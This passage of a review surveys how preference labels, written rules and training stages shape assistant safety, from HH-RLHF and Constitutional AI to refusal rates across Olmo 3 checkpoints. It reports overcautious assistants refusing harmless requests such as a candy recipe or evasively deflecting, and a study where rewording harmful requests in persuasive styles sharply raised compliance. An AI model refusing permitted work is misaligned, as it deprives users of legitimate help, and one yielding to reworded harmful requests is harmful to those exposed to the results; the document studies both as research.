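It isn't clear why fresh answers help so much. Google DeepMind's *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that neither the quality of the fixed data nor its coverage of possible answers could explain the gap on its own. Models trained on fixed pairs became good at telling which of two answers was better, but they wrote worse answers than models trained on fresh ones.

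### Rankings that change with model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared algorithms at four model sizes in about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models. All the models trained on GSM8K problems, whose answers are known, so the study used no human or AI labelers.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy, 1.5B model | GSM8K accuracy, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.2% | 75.8% |
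| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| A version of GRPO | 58.0% | Not run |

In Li's tests, SimPO was clearly the worst of these methods at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion. Li updated all the weights of the smaller model but only a small set of added weights in the larger one. This probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the two approaches differed little in a check at 3 billion parameters. In Tülu 3's tests at 8 billion parameters, SimPO was worse than SFT. Rankings of algorithms evidently don't carry over reliably from one model or dataset to another.

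None of the DPO variants Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters was significantly better than standard DPO. One variant led by 4.1 points, but after correcting for the number of variants tested, five runs each were too few to rule out chance. At the same model size, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, the training task, but only 0.5 on harder competition problems. Li didn't test helpfulness or safety.

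### What average scores leave out

The training algorithm can also affect how an assistant handles unfamiliar prompts and how varied its answers are. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with PPO on human labels, using LLaMA 7B as the base model and GPT-4 as the judge. PPO scored higher on every test set. Its lead didn't clearly grow when the models summarized news articles instead of Reddit posts, but it did grow on instructions with several steps that built on each other, the least familiar prompts in the study.

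PPO's summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT's. Some of this difference seems to come from PPO itself. Kirk and colleagues also had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Across different posts, the summaries chosen this way were about as varied as SFT's, while PPO's were slightly less varied. The same human labels had different effects on variety depending on how the team used them. A stronger KL penalty didn't restore the variety of PPO's summaries.

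Newer evidence makes it harder to blame reinforcement learning in general for making models' answers less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, using 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. In the Think version, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO another 4%. In the Instruct version, SFT removed 38% and DPO 23%. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, with no SFT or DPO, preserved 93% of its variety.

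Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the training data, because both went through the same kinds of training. Two teacher models wrote the demonstrations for Think, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. However, Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, so the two models aren't independent. Giving up some variety can also be worthwhile. On story prompts, both versions lost about 63% of their variety, but an LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

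### Label effects beside algorithm effects

The experiments that report average benchmark scores allow a rough comparison of sizes:

| What changed | Model | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels or labels based on model size | Tülu 3, 8B | 0.5 |
| Which of five AI judges labeled the answers | Tülu 3, 8B | Up to 0.7 |
| DPO or PPO, on the same pairs | Tülu 2, 13B | 0.1 to 1.2 |
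| Learning rate, on the same pairs | Tülu 3, 70B | 1.7 to 3.2 |
| HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback | Tülu 2, 13B | 3.2 to 4.3 |
| Settings for length-normalized DPO | Tülu 3, 8B | Up to 10.5 |

Changing only the labels had the smallest effects. Changing the whole dataset had a larger effect, but it also replaced the prompts and answers. Bad settings could have a larger effect than either change. None of these rows compares human and AI labels on the same answers. The matched experiments that made this comparison measured win rates instead. Lee and colleagues found that the two kinds of labels tied on two tasks, while Dubois and colleagues found a 5-point advantage for human labels. Lanchantin and colleagues' 30-point gain from fresh answers is also in win rate, but with a different judge and opponent.

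A fair test of human labels therefore needs separate tuning for each arm, even when both arms use the same algorithm. The learning rate that suited one of Tülu 3's mixtures was wrong for the other, so identical settings can favor one set of labels by accident. Dubois and colleagues were right to tune PPO separately for human and AI labels. It is safest to give each arm the same number of tuning runs and report all of them.

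## Harmlessness learned from comparisons and from written rules

Preference labels make an assistant safer only if the labelers are judging safety, and InstructGPT's contractors and Chatbot Arena's voters mostly weren't. Some developers had people compare answers for harm as a separate task. Others wrote rules for the assistant's behavior and had a language model apply them.

### Two sets of comparisons at Anthropic

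Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons from crowd workers. For helpfulness, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers (red-teaming) and picked the *more* harmful one. Anthropic then trained its reward models to favor the less harmful answer. Workers were mostly left to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The HH-RLHF dataset comes from this project.

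The helpfulness and harmlessness labels often conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness labels, and the reverse was also true. This makes sense because a detailed plan for a bank robbery wins a comparison for helpfulness but loses one for harmlessness.

Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons learned to judge both, and large models handled the mixture better than small ones. When the team gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter reward model and by only 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one.

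The finished assistants showed the same conflict. The one trained only for helpfulness was far easier to red-team than the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. That second assistant was much less harmful and still very helpful. This is strong evidence that comparisons about harm can make an assistant safer where comparisons about helpfulness don't. But the harmlessness data also added thousands of red-team prompts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

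### Why the assistant became evasive

Early versions of Anthropic's assistant overreacted to anything sensitive, for example by telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A reply like "I can't answer that" scores very well on red-team prompts, and the assistant only has to recognize a harmful request to know when to use it.

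Recognizing harmful requests seems fairly easy. A detector built only from ordinary conversations measured how unusual the model's internal representation of a new prompt was. Given one harmful and one ordinary prompt, it rated the harmful one as more unusual about 85% of the time. Adding just ten harmful examples raised that to about 94%.

The labeling task made the evasiveness worse. Because workers kept choosing the more harmful answer, conversations drifted toward harm, and the assistant learned from the data what to avoid but not what a good reply looks like. The team wanted a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for an assistant that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of a harmful plan. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and planned to have workers choose the best answer in future.

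So the evasiveness came at least partly from the question the workers had to answer. An AI labeler given the same question might well have caused the same problem.

### Adding safety data to Llama 2 in steps

Meta's annotators also wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, and for these they chose the *safer* of two responses. Touvron and colleagues report that only 18% of the safety pairs contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% of pairs and unsafe in 35%, so most of the labels recorded a difference in degree of safety.

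During PPO, Meta combined the separate safety and helpfulness reward models with a simple rule:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one example, an answer explaining how to set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. If the prompt has a risk tag, the rule uses the safety score. Otherwise, it uses the helpfulness score, because 0.21 is above the safety threshold. The tags matter because the threshold flags only 55% of unsafe answers, although 89% of the answers it flags are unsafe.

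Llama 2's most informative safety experiment kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. The team then fine-tuned the base model for two passes over each mixture. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the very worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

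Those scores came from Meta's own reward models, which were trained on the same kind of labels. The steady trend is still good evidence that the safety data made the difference, since the helpfulness data stayed the same. But the safety data contained its own prompts and answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

False refusals also rose, from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts and from 15% to 27% (about 25 more prompts) on a set of 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. The model trained on all the safety data refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a candy. When a user asked it to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice, it refused on the grounds that such opinions didn't belong in a professional setting.

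The helpfulness reward model scored that answer 0.04, compared with 0.81 for the answer from the model trained on half the safety data. Such failures barely changed the average helpfulness score because few ordinary requests look dangerous, so a developer who checked only the averages would have concluded that the extra safety data had not reduced helpfulness.

### A cost model with an adjustable penalty

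At Peking University, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treated harm as a limit on what the assistant could do to be helpful. Crowd workers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model *R*. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks trained a cost model *C*, which should score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Training then tries to solve this problem:

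$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The number *d* sets how strict the limit is. The algorithm maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it once the assistant is safe enough to meet the limit.

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.5, the full answer scores 2.5 and the refusal 0.5, so training favors the full answer. With λ at 2, the full answer scores 1 and the refusal 2, so training favors the refusal.

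The team applied this method to Alpaca-7B, an early SFT model, in three rounds with new comparisons each time. Crowd workers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, equivalent to win rates of about 89% and 80% against the original. The large gain in helpfulness makes it unlikely that the model had simply learned to refuse everything.

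Dai and colleagues also had labelers weigh helpfulness and harm together, giving a single overall preference for each pair of answers from the first round. Labelers agreed with each other on 61.65% of these judgments, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Training with PPO on these overall preferences made the assistant clearly more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did.

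This is one of the few tests that changed what human labelers were asked while keeping the answers they judged the same. It also changed the training method, because with a single preference there is nothing to balance with λ. To test the effect of adjusting λ, the team kept the separate labels and tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even moderate weights did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. So at least some of the method's advantage came from adjusting the penalty.

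*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes the cost model because it has to give one of two answers a higher cost even when both are harmless. This objection is only partly right. Costs of −3 and −2 satisfy the ranking while marking both answers as safe, and another part of the loss pushes the costs of safe answers below zero. But the pressure to separate the two costs can still push a harmless answer's cost above zero, and the paper includes safe answers that the cost model scored as unsafe.

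Their alternative is to train the cost model only to classify answers. Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm, so it isn't clear which design is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) kept the original division, training the reward model on helpfulness labels and the cost model on harmlessness labels.

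### Constitutional AI, step by step

Anthropic's next approach used no human labels for harmlessness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced them with a "constitution" of short written principles and a few worked examples. They started from an assistant trained with RLHF on helpfulness comparisons alone, which readily answered harmful requests. The procedure then had six steps:

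1. The assistant answers a red-team prompt. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. A written instruction tells the assistant to find what is harmful in its answer. It writes a critique, pointing out that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy.
3. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the hacking and mentions the legal risk. The assistant goes through the critique and revision four times, each time with a principle drawn at random from 16.
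4. The team fine-tunes a base model on the revised answers, along with the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary prompts.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each red-team prompt. A separate language model reads both, along with a randomly chosen principle, and gives a probability that each is the better one. These probabilities become the harmlessness labels.
6. The team trains one reward model on 182,831 of these AI-labeled pairs and 135,296 human-labeled pairs about helpfulness. They then train the fine-tuned model against it with reinforcement learning.

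People therefore still supplied about 43% of the comparisons. They also wrote the principles and 42,496 of the red-team prompts. Nvidia later divided the work similarly for Nemotron 3 Nano.

The team tested several parts of the procedure by scoring the answers with reward models trained on human labels. Each round of revision made the answers more harmless but less helpful. Writing a critique first helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones, whose critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The number of principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores, although the team thought more principles made the revisions more varied.

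The form of the AI labels mattered more, with probabilities working much better than all-or-nothing labels. When the labeling model reasoned before choosing, it nearly always assigned its choice a probability close to 100%, so the team limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

Touvron and colleagues at Meta used a shorter version of the critique-and-revision stage for Llama 2. They put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a dangerous prompt, then fine-tuned the model to give the resulting answer without the instruction. This could increase false refusals on harmless prompts, so they used it only on prompts meant to provoke harm. They also kept the new answer only if the safety reward model, which was trained on human labels, scored it higher than the original answer.

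### What the crowd workers' verdict isolates

To compare the finished assistants, crowd workers held conversations in which two models answered at each turn, and they picked the better answer. Anthropic collected 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. The workers' choices put the four main kinds of assistant in this order:

| Assistant | Source of harmlessness training | Harmlessness rank |
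|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, all steps | Written principles, through revisions and AI labels | 1 |
| RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness | Human comparisons | 2 |
| Constitutional AI, SFT only | Written principles, through revisions | 3 |
| RLHF for helpfulness only | None | 4 |

The constitutional assistant was also less harmful than the RLHF assistants at the same level of helpfulness. The assistant in the first row was trained directly from the one in the third, so the difference between them is good evidence that reinforcement learning with AI labels added a lot to SFT on the revised answers. The difference between the first and second rows is much weaker evidence that AI labels are better than human ones.

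One reason is that reinforcement learning for the constitutional assistant began from a model already trained on revised answers, while the RLHF assistant began from a base model. Bai and colleagues did use the same prompts and settings for every reinforcement learning run, which rules out some other explanations.

The instructions to the evaluators are a bigger problem. Anthropic told them to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels behind the RLHF assistant came from the earlier project, in which workers picked the more harmful answer. Those labels had probably rewarded the evasiveness that the new evaluation penalized. The evaluators also came from a different company than the earlier workers.

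Another measurement suggests that this change mattered. Late in training, crowd workers gave the RLHF assistant lower harmlessness ratings. But a model trained to predict how harmful people would find a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4, scored the same assistant as less and less harmful. The most likely explanation is that the RLHF assistant was becoming more evasive, so part of the constitutional assistant's lead came from how it refused. On the same 0-to-4 scale, the helpful-only assistant became more harmful during training.

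Lee and colleagues' evidence that AI labels are better for harmlessness has a similar weakness, because the AI and human labelers had different instructions. In both studies, the AI's instructions were closer to what the researchers wanted. Written rules make that easier to achieve, since developers can change a rule and relabel everything without hiring anyone. But neither study shows that people would do worse with the same instructions.

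When Anthropic ran constitutional training for too long, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation seemed to help, though the team judged this only by reading the answers.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A principle like "choose the less harmful answer" leaves much of the judgment to the labeler. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) used far more detailed rules. Vague instructions had caused problems with OpenAI's human labelers too. Some labelers, when ranking answers to people who mentioned self-harm, favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries.

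The rules start from a policy under which the assistant should refuse some requests briefly, decline others with more care, and answer the rest. For instance, it should acknowledge a user's distress when refusing a request about methods of self-harm, but it should classify a hateful message when asked to.

OpenAI then broke good and bad behavior into simple statements that are true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. The total reward adds these estimates to the score of a reward model trained only on human helpfulness comparisons:

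$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here *φ_i* is usually the estimated probability that statement *i* is true, and *w_i* is a weight that can be positive or negative. Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions a 3 and a polite refusal a 1. If the rules subtract 4 from the instructions and add 1 to the refusal, the totals are −1 and 2, and training favors the refusal. A refusal that lectures the user might total 1, above the instructions but below the polite refusal.

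To set the weights, the team had a model write several answers of known quality to each prompt. For a request the assistant should refuse, it wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The team then chose weights that ranked the answers in the right order. Researchers labeled only 518 answers by hand, which they used to refine the prompts for the grading model. The smallest grading model judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

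Mu and colleagues compared three ways to train the assistant:

| Training signal for safety | Combined score for safety and usefulness |
|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | 97.1 |
| None (human helpfulness data only) | 95.8 |
| Human feedback | 91.7 |

The combined score is an F1 score, which is high only if an assistant does well on both measures. An assistant that was perfectly safe but useful only 85% of the time would score 91.9. Human feedback and the rules made the assistant about equally safe, but the rules caused far fewer refusals of safe requests. Training on human safety labels produced a lower combined score than no safety training.

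That doesn't mean OpenAI would have been better off without the human labels. The F1 score weights safety and usefulness equally, but a developer might accept some extra refusals to prevent one dangerous answer. The rules may also have had an advantage because they were written to match the same kind of policy that defined good behavior in the test.

The experiment also changed how judgments were used to train the assistant. Developers usually have to train a reward model on human labels, whereas this experiment scored each new answer directly against the rules. Direct scoring had also worked better than a reward model in Lee and colleagues' test on summaries. Still, the study is strong evidence that detailed rules and very little human labeling can produce a safe assistant that refuses less often, at least where developers know exactly what they want.

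OpenAI's later method, deliberative alignment, teaches the model the rules themselves. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for models that reason before they answer. The model learns to recall the relevant parts of a written safety policy and work out how they apply to the request. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in models trained this way to the base model. If that is right, learning the policy doesn't fully override what a model learned in pretraining.

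### Turning people's reasons into rules

Someone still has to decide what the rules should be. Anthropic's researchers chose their 16 principles informally and thought a wider group should develop future versions. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to do this using what people had written about their preferences and values.

An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, is meant to derive principles from preference labels alone, but a label doesn't record the reason for a choice. In one example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask what this means, and the preferred one is longer. The annotators wrote that they disliked the other answer's tone, which they found dismissive and a little snarky. A model given only the label could easily infer that people want more detail.

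Bell and colleagues therefore used the reasons annotators had written for their choices in HelpSteer2, along with survey answers from PRISM, a dataset in which people described how they thought AI should behave in any task. A language model rewrote these texts as general principles, and the team grouped similar ones and summarized each group. The final constitution had ten principles, five from each source.

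Words related to safety appeared in 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 records and 10.7% of the PRISM records, and words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% and 11.5%. People comparing answers from a model that already behaves well have little reason to mention dangers they don't see. Rules derived only from ordinary comparisons will therefore tend to leave out rare but serious harms, much as training on helpfulness comparisons alone did at Anthropic.

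Of 51 people who compared the new constitution with one from the earlier method, 41 personally preferred the new one. Another 50 people rated the principles individually and saw little difference between the two sets. People seem to have cared more about what a constitution covered as a whole than about the wording of any one principle.

The team then trained two copies of the Mistral-7B base model with critiques, revisions and DPO on AI labels, using a different constitution for each. They gave both models 100 red-team prompts and sorted the answers by theme. Harmful or violent suggestions appeared in 11% of answers from the model with the new constitution and 37% of those from the other model. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and social bias.

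A 26-point difference is too large to be sampling error with 100 prompts, and only the constitution changed between the two models. The content of the rules can evidently matter a lot, even though the number of principles made no significant difference at Anthropic. But the researchers trained only one model with each constitution and judged the answers themselves.

The new constitution also added both the annotators' reasons and the survey answers to the old one. The survey answers probably account for most of the safety gain, since safety came up much more often in them. A third model, trained with principles from the annotators' reasons alone, would have tested this. Bell and colleagues also warn that the people who supplied the reasons and values never saw the finished principles, and therefore recommend checking such a constitution with the people it would affect before training a model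 on it.

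## Which training stage makes a model refuse

Most open training recipes have no separate stage for harmlessness, yet the resulting models refuse many dangerous requests. Developers mix examples of refusal into data that is mostly about other things, so it isn't obvious which stage teaches the model to refuse. The Allen Institute for AI published Olmo 3's weights after each stage of training, so outsiders can give every version the same harmful requests and see after which stage the model starts refusing them.

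### Unsafe rates after each stage of Olmo 3

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 436 requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of harm, and 1,200 from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The models answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave real help in doing the harm. The last column gives the developers' own safety scores from *Olmo 3*, where higher is safer.

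| Model | Unsafe rate, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe rate, AILuminate | Developers' safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | – |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 65.8 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 67.7 |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 70.7 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 89.5 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 89.9 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 87.6 |

The unsafe rate fell mainly during SFT. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, so Instruct had been through two rounds of training on demonstrations when it reached an unsafe rate of 3.0%. The first round cut the SORRY-Bench rate by 30 percentage points and the second by another 6. No later stage of Instruct's training lowered the rate further, and on AILuminate the final model's unsafe rate was twice that of the SFT model.

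DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches and on both benchmarks. For Instruct on SORRY-Bench, the increase was only about ten requests, and when Latif and colleagues ran the same SFT model again, they got 3.9% instead of 3.0%. The AILuminate increase was about 50 requests, which is much less likely to be chance. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, a smaller model that flagged many more answers, the increase was larger, from 14.2% before DPO to 24.9% after it.

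All 1,636 requests were harmful, so these tests give no over-refusal rate to set beside the unsafe rates.

The Think models were less safe than the Instruct models at every stage. Some of that gap may come from reasoning aloud rather than from what the models learned in training. Users can switch the reasoning of Qwen3 models on or off without changing the weights, and Latif and colleagues found that switching it on raised the share of final answers that were unsafe by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points at four model sizes. The smallest of those increases could be due to chance.

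### What a low unsafe rate can hide

A rambling continuation with no usable help counts as safe, just as a refusal does, so the base model's 39.0% doesn't mean that it refused the other 61% of requests.

The Olmo team trained its RL-Zero models with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. After training on general chat, where an LLM judge rewards good answers, the unsafe rate rose to 55.7% on SORRY-Bench and 59.3% on AILuminate. The model had presumably learned to answer requests, including harmful ones.

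Training on instructions that a program can check, such as word limits, instead cut the rates to 10.3% and 13.9%. A reward for obeying word limits seems unlikely to teach a model to refuse. The model may have learned to write text that met the limits but was of little use, and the audit didn't count refusals separately. None of the five RL-Zero models got close to the Instruct SFT model's 3.0%.

The base model had also been trained on some examples of assistant behavior, because its developers put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of pretraining. Some of that text may have contained refusals.

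### Why the developers' scores look different

DPO made both 7-billion-parameter models slightly safer by the developers' own measure. The results most likely disagree because that measure also gives credit for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, as the safety score did in the earlier test suites on which Olmo 3's is based.

An SFT model might refuse 97% of harmful requests and answer 82% of harmless ones, for an average of 89.5. If DPO then made it more willing to answer everything, it might refuse 93% of the harmful requests and answer 87% of the harmless ones. The average would rise to 90, while the unsafe rate would more than double, from 3% to 7%. Such a shift would explain both sets of results, but confirming it would require the over-refusal rate at each stage.

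Sampling settings are a less likely explanation. The Olmo team sampled answers with some randomness, while Latif and colleagues took the most probable token at each step. But when they varied the randomness for the Instruct SFT model, its SORRY-Bench rate stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% at ordinary settings.

The two sets of results also agree that Think is much less safe than Instruct, and that the final 7-billion-parameter Instruct model is less safe than its SFT version. At 32 billion parameters, the developers' own safety score for Instruct fell from 92.1 to 88.9 after DPO.

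The preference pairs may partly explain the damage. Many of the chosen answers came from Qwen3-32B, which scored 81.6 on the developers' safety test with its reasoning off, lower than the Olmo Instruct SFT models that its answers were used to train. Under the delta learning hypothesis, though, the effect of training depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and that difference should have favored safety. The rejected answers came from Qwen3-0.6B, for which Latif and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 47.1%, compared with 18.3% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The pairs may have made the models more willing to help in general, and this may have outweighed whatever they taught about harm.

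This result is specific to these pairs and doesn't hold for DPO or preference labels in general. Training on comparisons in which raters judged harm directly has made assistants safer, while training on Chatbot Arena's votes made Tülu 2 less safe.

### How demonstrations teach refusal

A refusal is an ordinary demonstration whose answer is "I can't help with that". Its first few tokens matter most because a model tends to continue an answer the way it began, refusing after "I can't" and helping after "Sure, here is". If a base model gives the refusing opening a 2% chance after a request for a phishing email, the loss on that opening is 3.9, far above the loss on most ordinary text, so training strongly raises its probability.

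*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) measured how many safety demonstrations a model needs by fine-tuning LLaMA models on ordinary instructions mixed with different numbers of these demonstrations. A few hundred, about 3% of the training examples, made the models substantially safer without much effect on standard tests of ability, and the training used no preference labels. A small number probably suffices because the model can already distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, as Anthropic's detector did after seeing ten examples, and only has to learn how to respond to the harmful ones.

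With too many safety demonstrations, however, the models began to over-refuse, turning down harmless requests that merely resembled dangerous ones. If every alarming word in the training data is followed by a refusal, the model can't learn from that data that the word itself isn't the reason for refusing.

A model's sensitivity to wording can also lead it to comply with harmful requests. Latif and colleagues rewrote SORRY-Bench's requests in 20 styles, keeping the harmful intent. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct complied with 28.2% of the original requests and 94.3% of those in the most effective style, a form of persuasion. Claude Opus 4.8's compliance rose from 23.2% to 58.5% in its own worst style. These are worst cases, scored by SORRY-Bench's stricter judge, and Olmo 3 wasn't tested. Still, an unsafe rate of 3.0% on plainly worded requests is weak evidence of how a model handles a determined user.

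### Who wrote the refusals

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 used the same three collections of safety prompts. CoCoNot contains requests an assistant should decline for various reasons, including requests it can't fulfill. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain harmful requests, both plain and disguised, along with harmless ones that look similar. The harmless ones are included to limit over-refusal, so not every safety demonstration is a refusal.

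| Olmo 3 stage | Safety prompts | Share of prompts | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT, 7B | 89,642 | 4.0% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Instruct SFT | 110,295 | 5.1% | Existing model-written answers, with those from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replaced by GPT-4.1's |
| Think DPO | 11,881 | 5.9% | Qwen3-32B (chosen) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected) |
| Instruct DPO | 26,671 | 10.3% | The same two models, plus pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 |
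| Reinforcement learning | No safety category | – | The model being trained |

Safety prompts made up a larger share of the DPO data than of the SFT data, but the unsafe rate still rose during DPO. The number of safety prompts is evidently a poor predictor of how a stage will affect refusal.

Language models wrote the answers in every row, though human preferences could still have reached Olmo 3 through them.

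In an odd result related to the last row, the 32-billion-parameter Think model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when the Olmo team extended its reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300. The prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The team doesn't explain the jump. The judge for chat answers may have rewarded some refusals, or the model may have become better at recognizing harmless requests. The result is a good reason not to treat SFT as the only stage that can make a model safer.

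### Taking the safety examples out

The unsafe rates for Olmo 3 come from successive checkpoints, so they show when the rate fell but not why. SFT used about two million examples to teach Olmo to hold a conversation, reason and refuse, so isolating the effect of the safety examples requires an ablation.

Lambert and colleagues ran that experiment for Tülu 3. When they left the safety data out of SFT, the safety score dropped sharply and the scores for other skills barely moved. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* reports a similar experiment in reverse, adding increasing numbers of safety examples to a fixed set of ordinary instructions. Together, the two experiments indicate that safety demonstrations cause refusal and that SFT on ordinary requests isn't enough. They are much better evidence for this than the checkpoints.

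The Olmo team also tried adding safety data to a small SFT mixture, but *Olmo 3* reports only the effect on other skills. On an instruction-tuned model, the average over eight benchmarks fell from 29.0 to 27.0, and one coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0. On a reasoning model, the average rose from 39.2 to 40.9. Safety examples may have made up as much as half of these test mixtures, far more than in the final recipe, so the tests probably exaggerate the coding loss.

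This evidence doesn't show that refusal has to come from demonstrations. Anthropic took its 2022 assistant from a base model to reinforcement learning without training it to imitate written refusals, and human comparisons about harm still made it much less harmful. Olmo 3 learned to refuse during SFT at least partly because its developers first introduced refusals at that stage. Training a version with safety prompts only in its preference pairs would show how much the model can learn from those pairs alone.

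Developers can also add refusal at the end of training. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. At each step they made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the copies' answers, and moved the model's weights toward those of the copies with the best grades. A penalty kept the weights close to their original values. On 200 new harmful requests, the share of unsafe responses, counting the visible reasoning, fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on a mathematics test went from 93.0% to 92.5%.

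Training used only thirty requests, but each one received about 3,000 graded answers. The Claude model that graded them also judged the final test, and the team trained only one model this way. The grades penalized refusals of harmless requests, but we don't know whether over-refusal stayed low, because the only check used 32 harmless requests, 15 of which had been in the training set.

### Safety text at the end of pretraining

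Refusal can also depend on a model's training data before SFT, in a way that tests after SFT don't detect. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that had been trained on only 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text. One got ordinary web pages, and another got safety text consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback. The team repeated SFT and DPO three times.

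| Refusal of harmful requests | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Points lost during DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Points lost during DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Points lost during reinforcement learning on arithmetic | 16.9 | 6.1 |

After SFT, the two copies refused harmful requests at similar rates, with the safety copy refusing slightly less if anything. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the web copy refused about 57% of harmful requests and the safety copy about 64%. A developer who tested both after SFT would therefore have had no reason to prefer either, even though DPO would reduce the web copy's refusals more.

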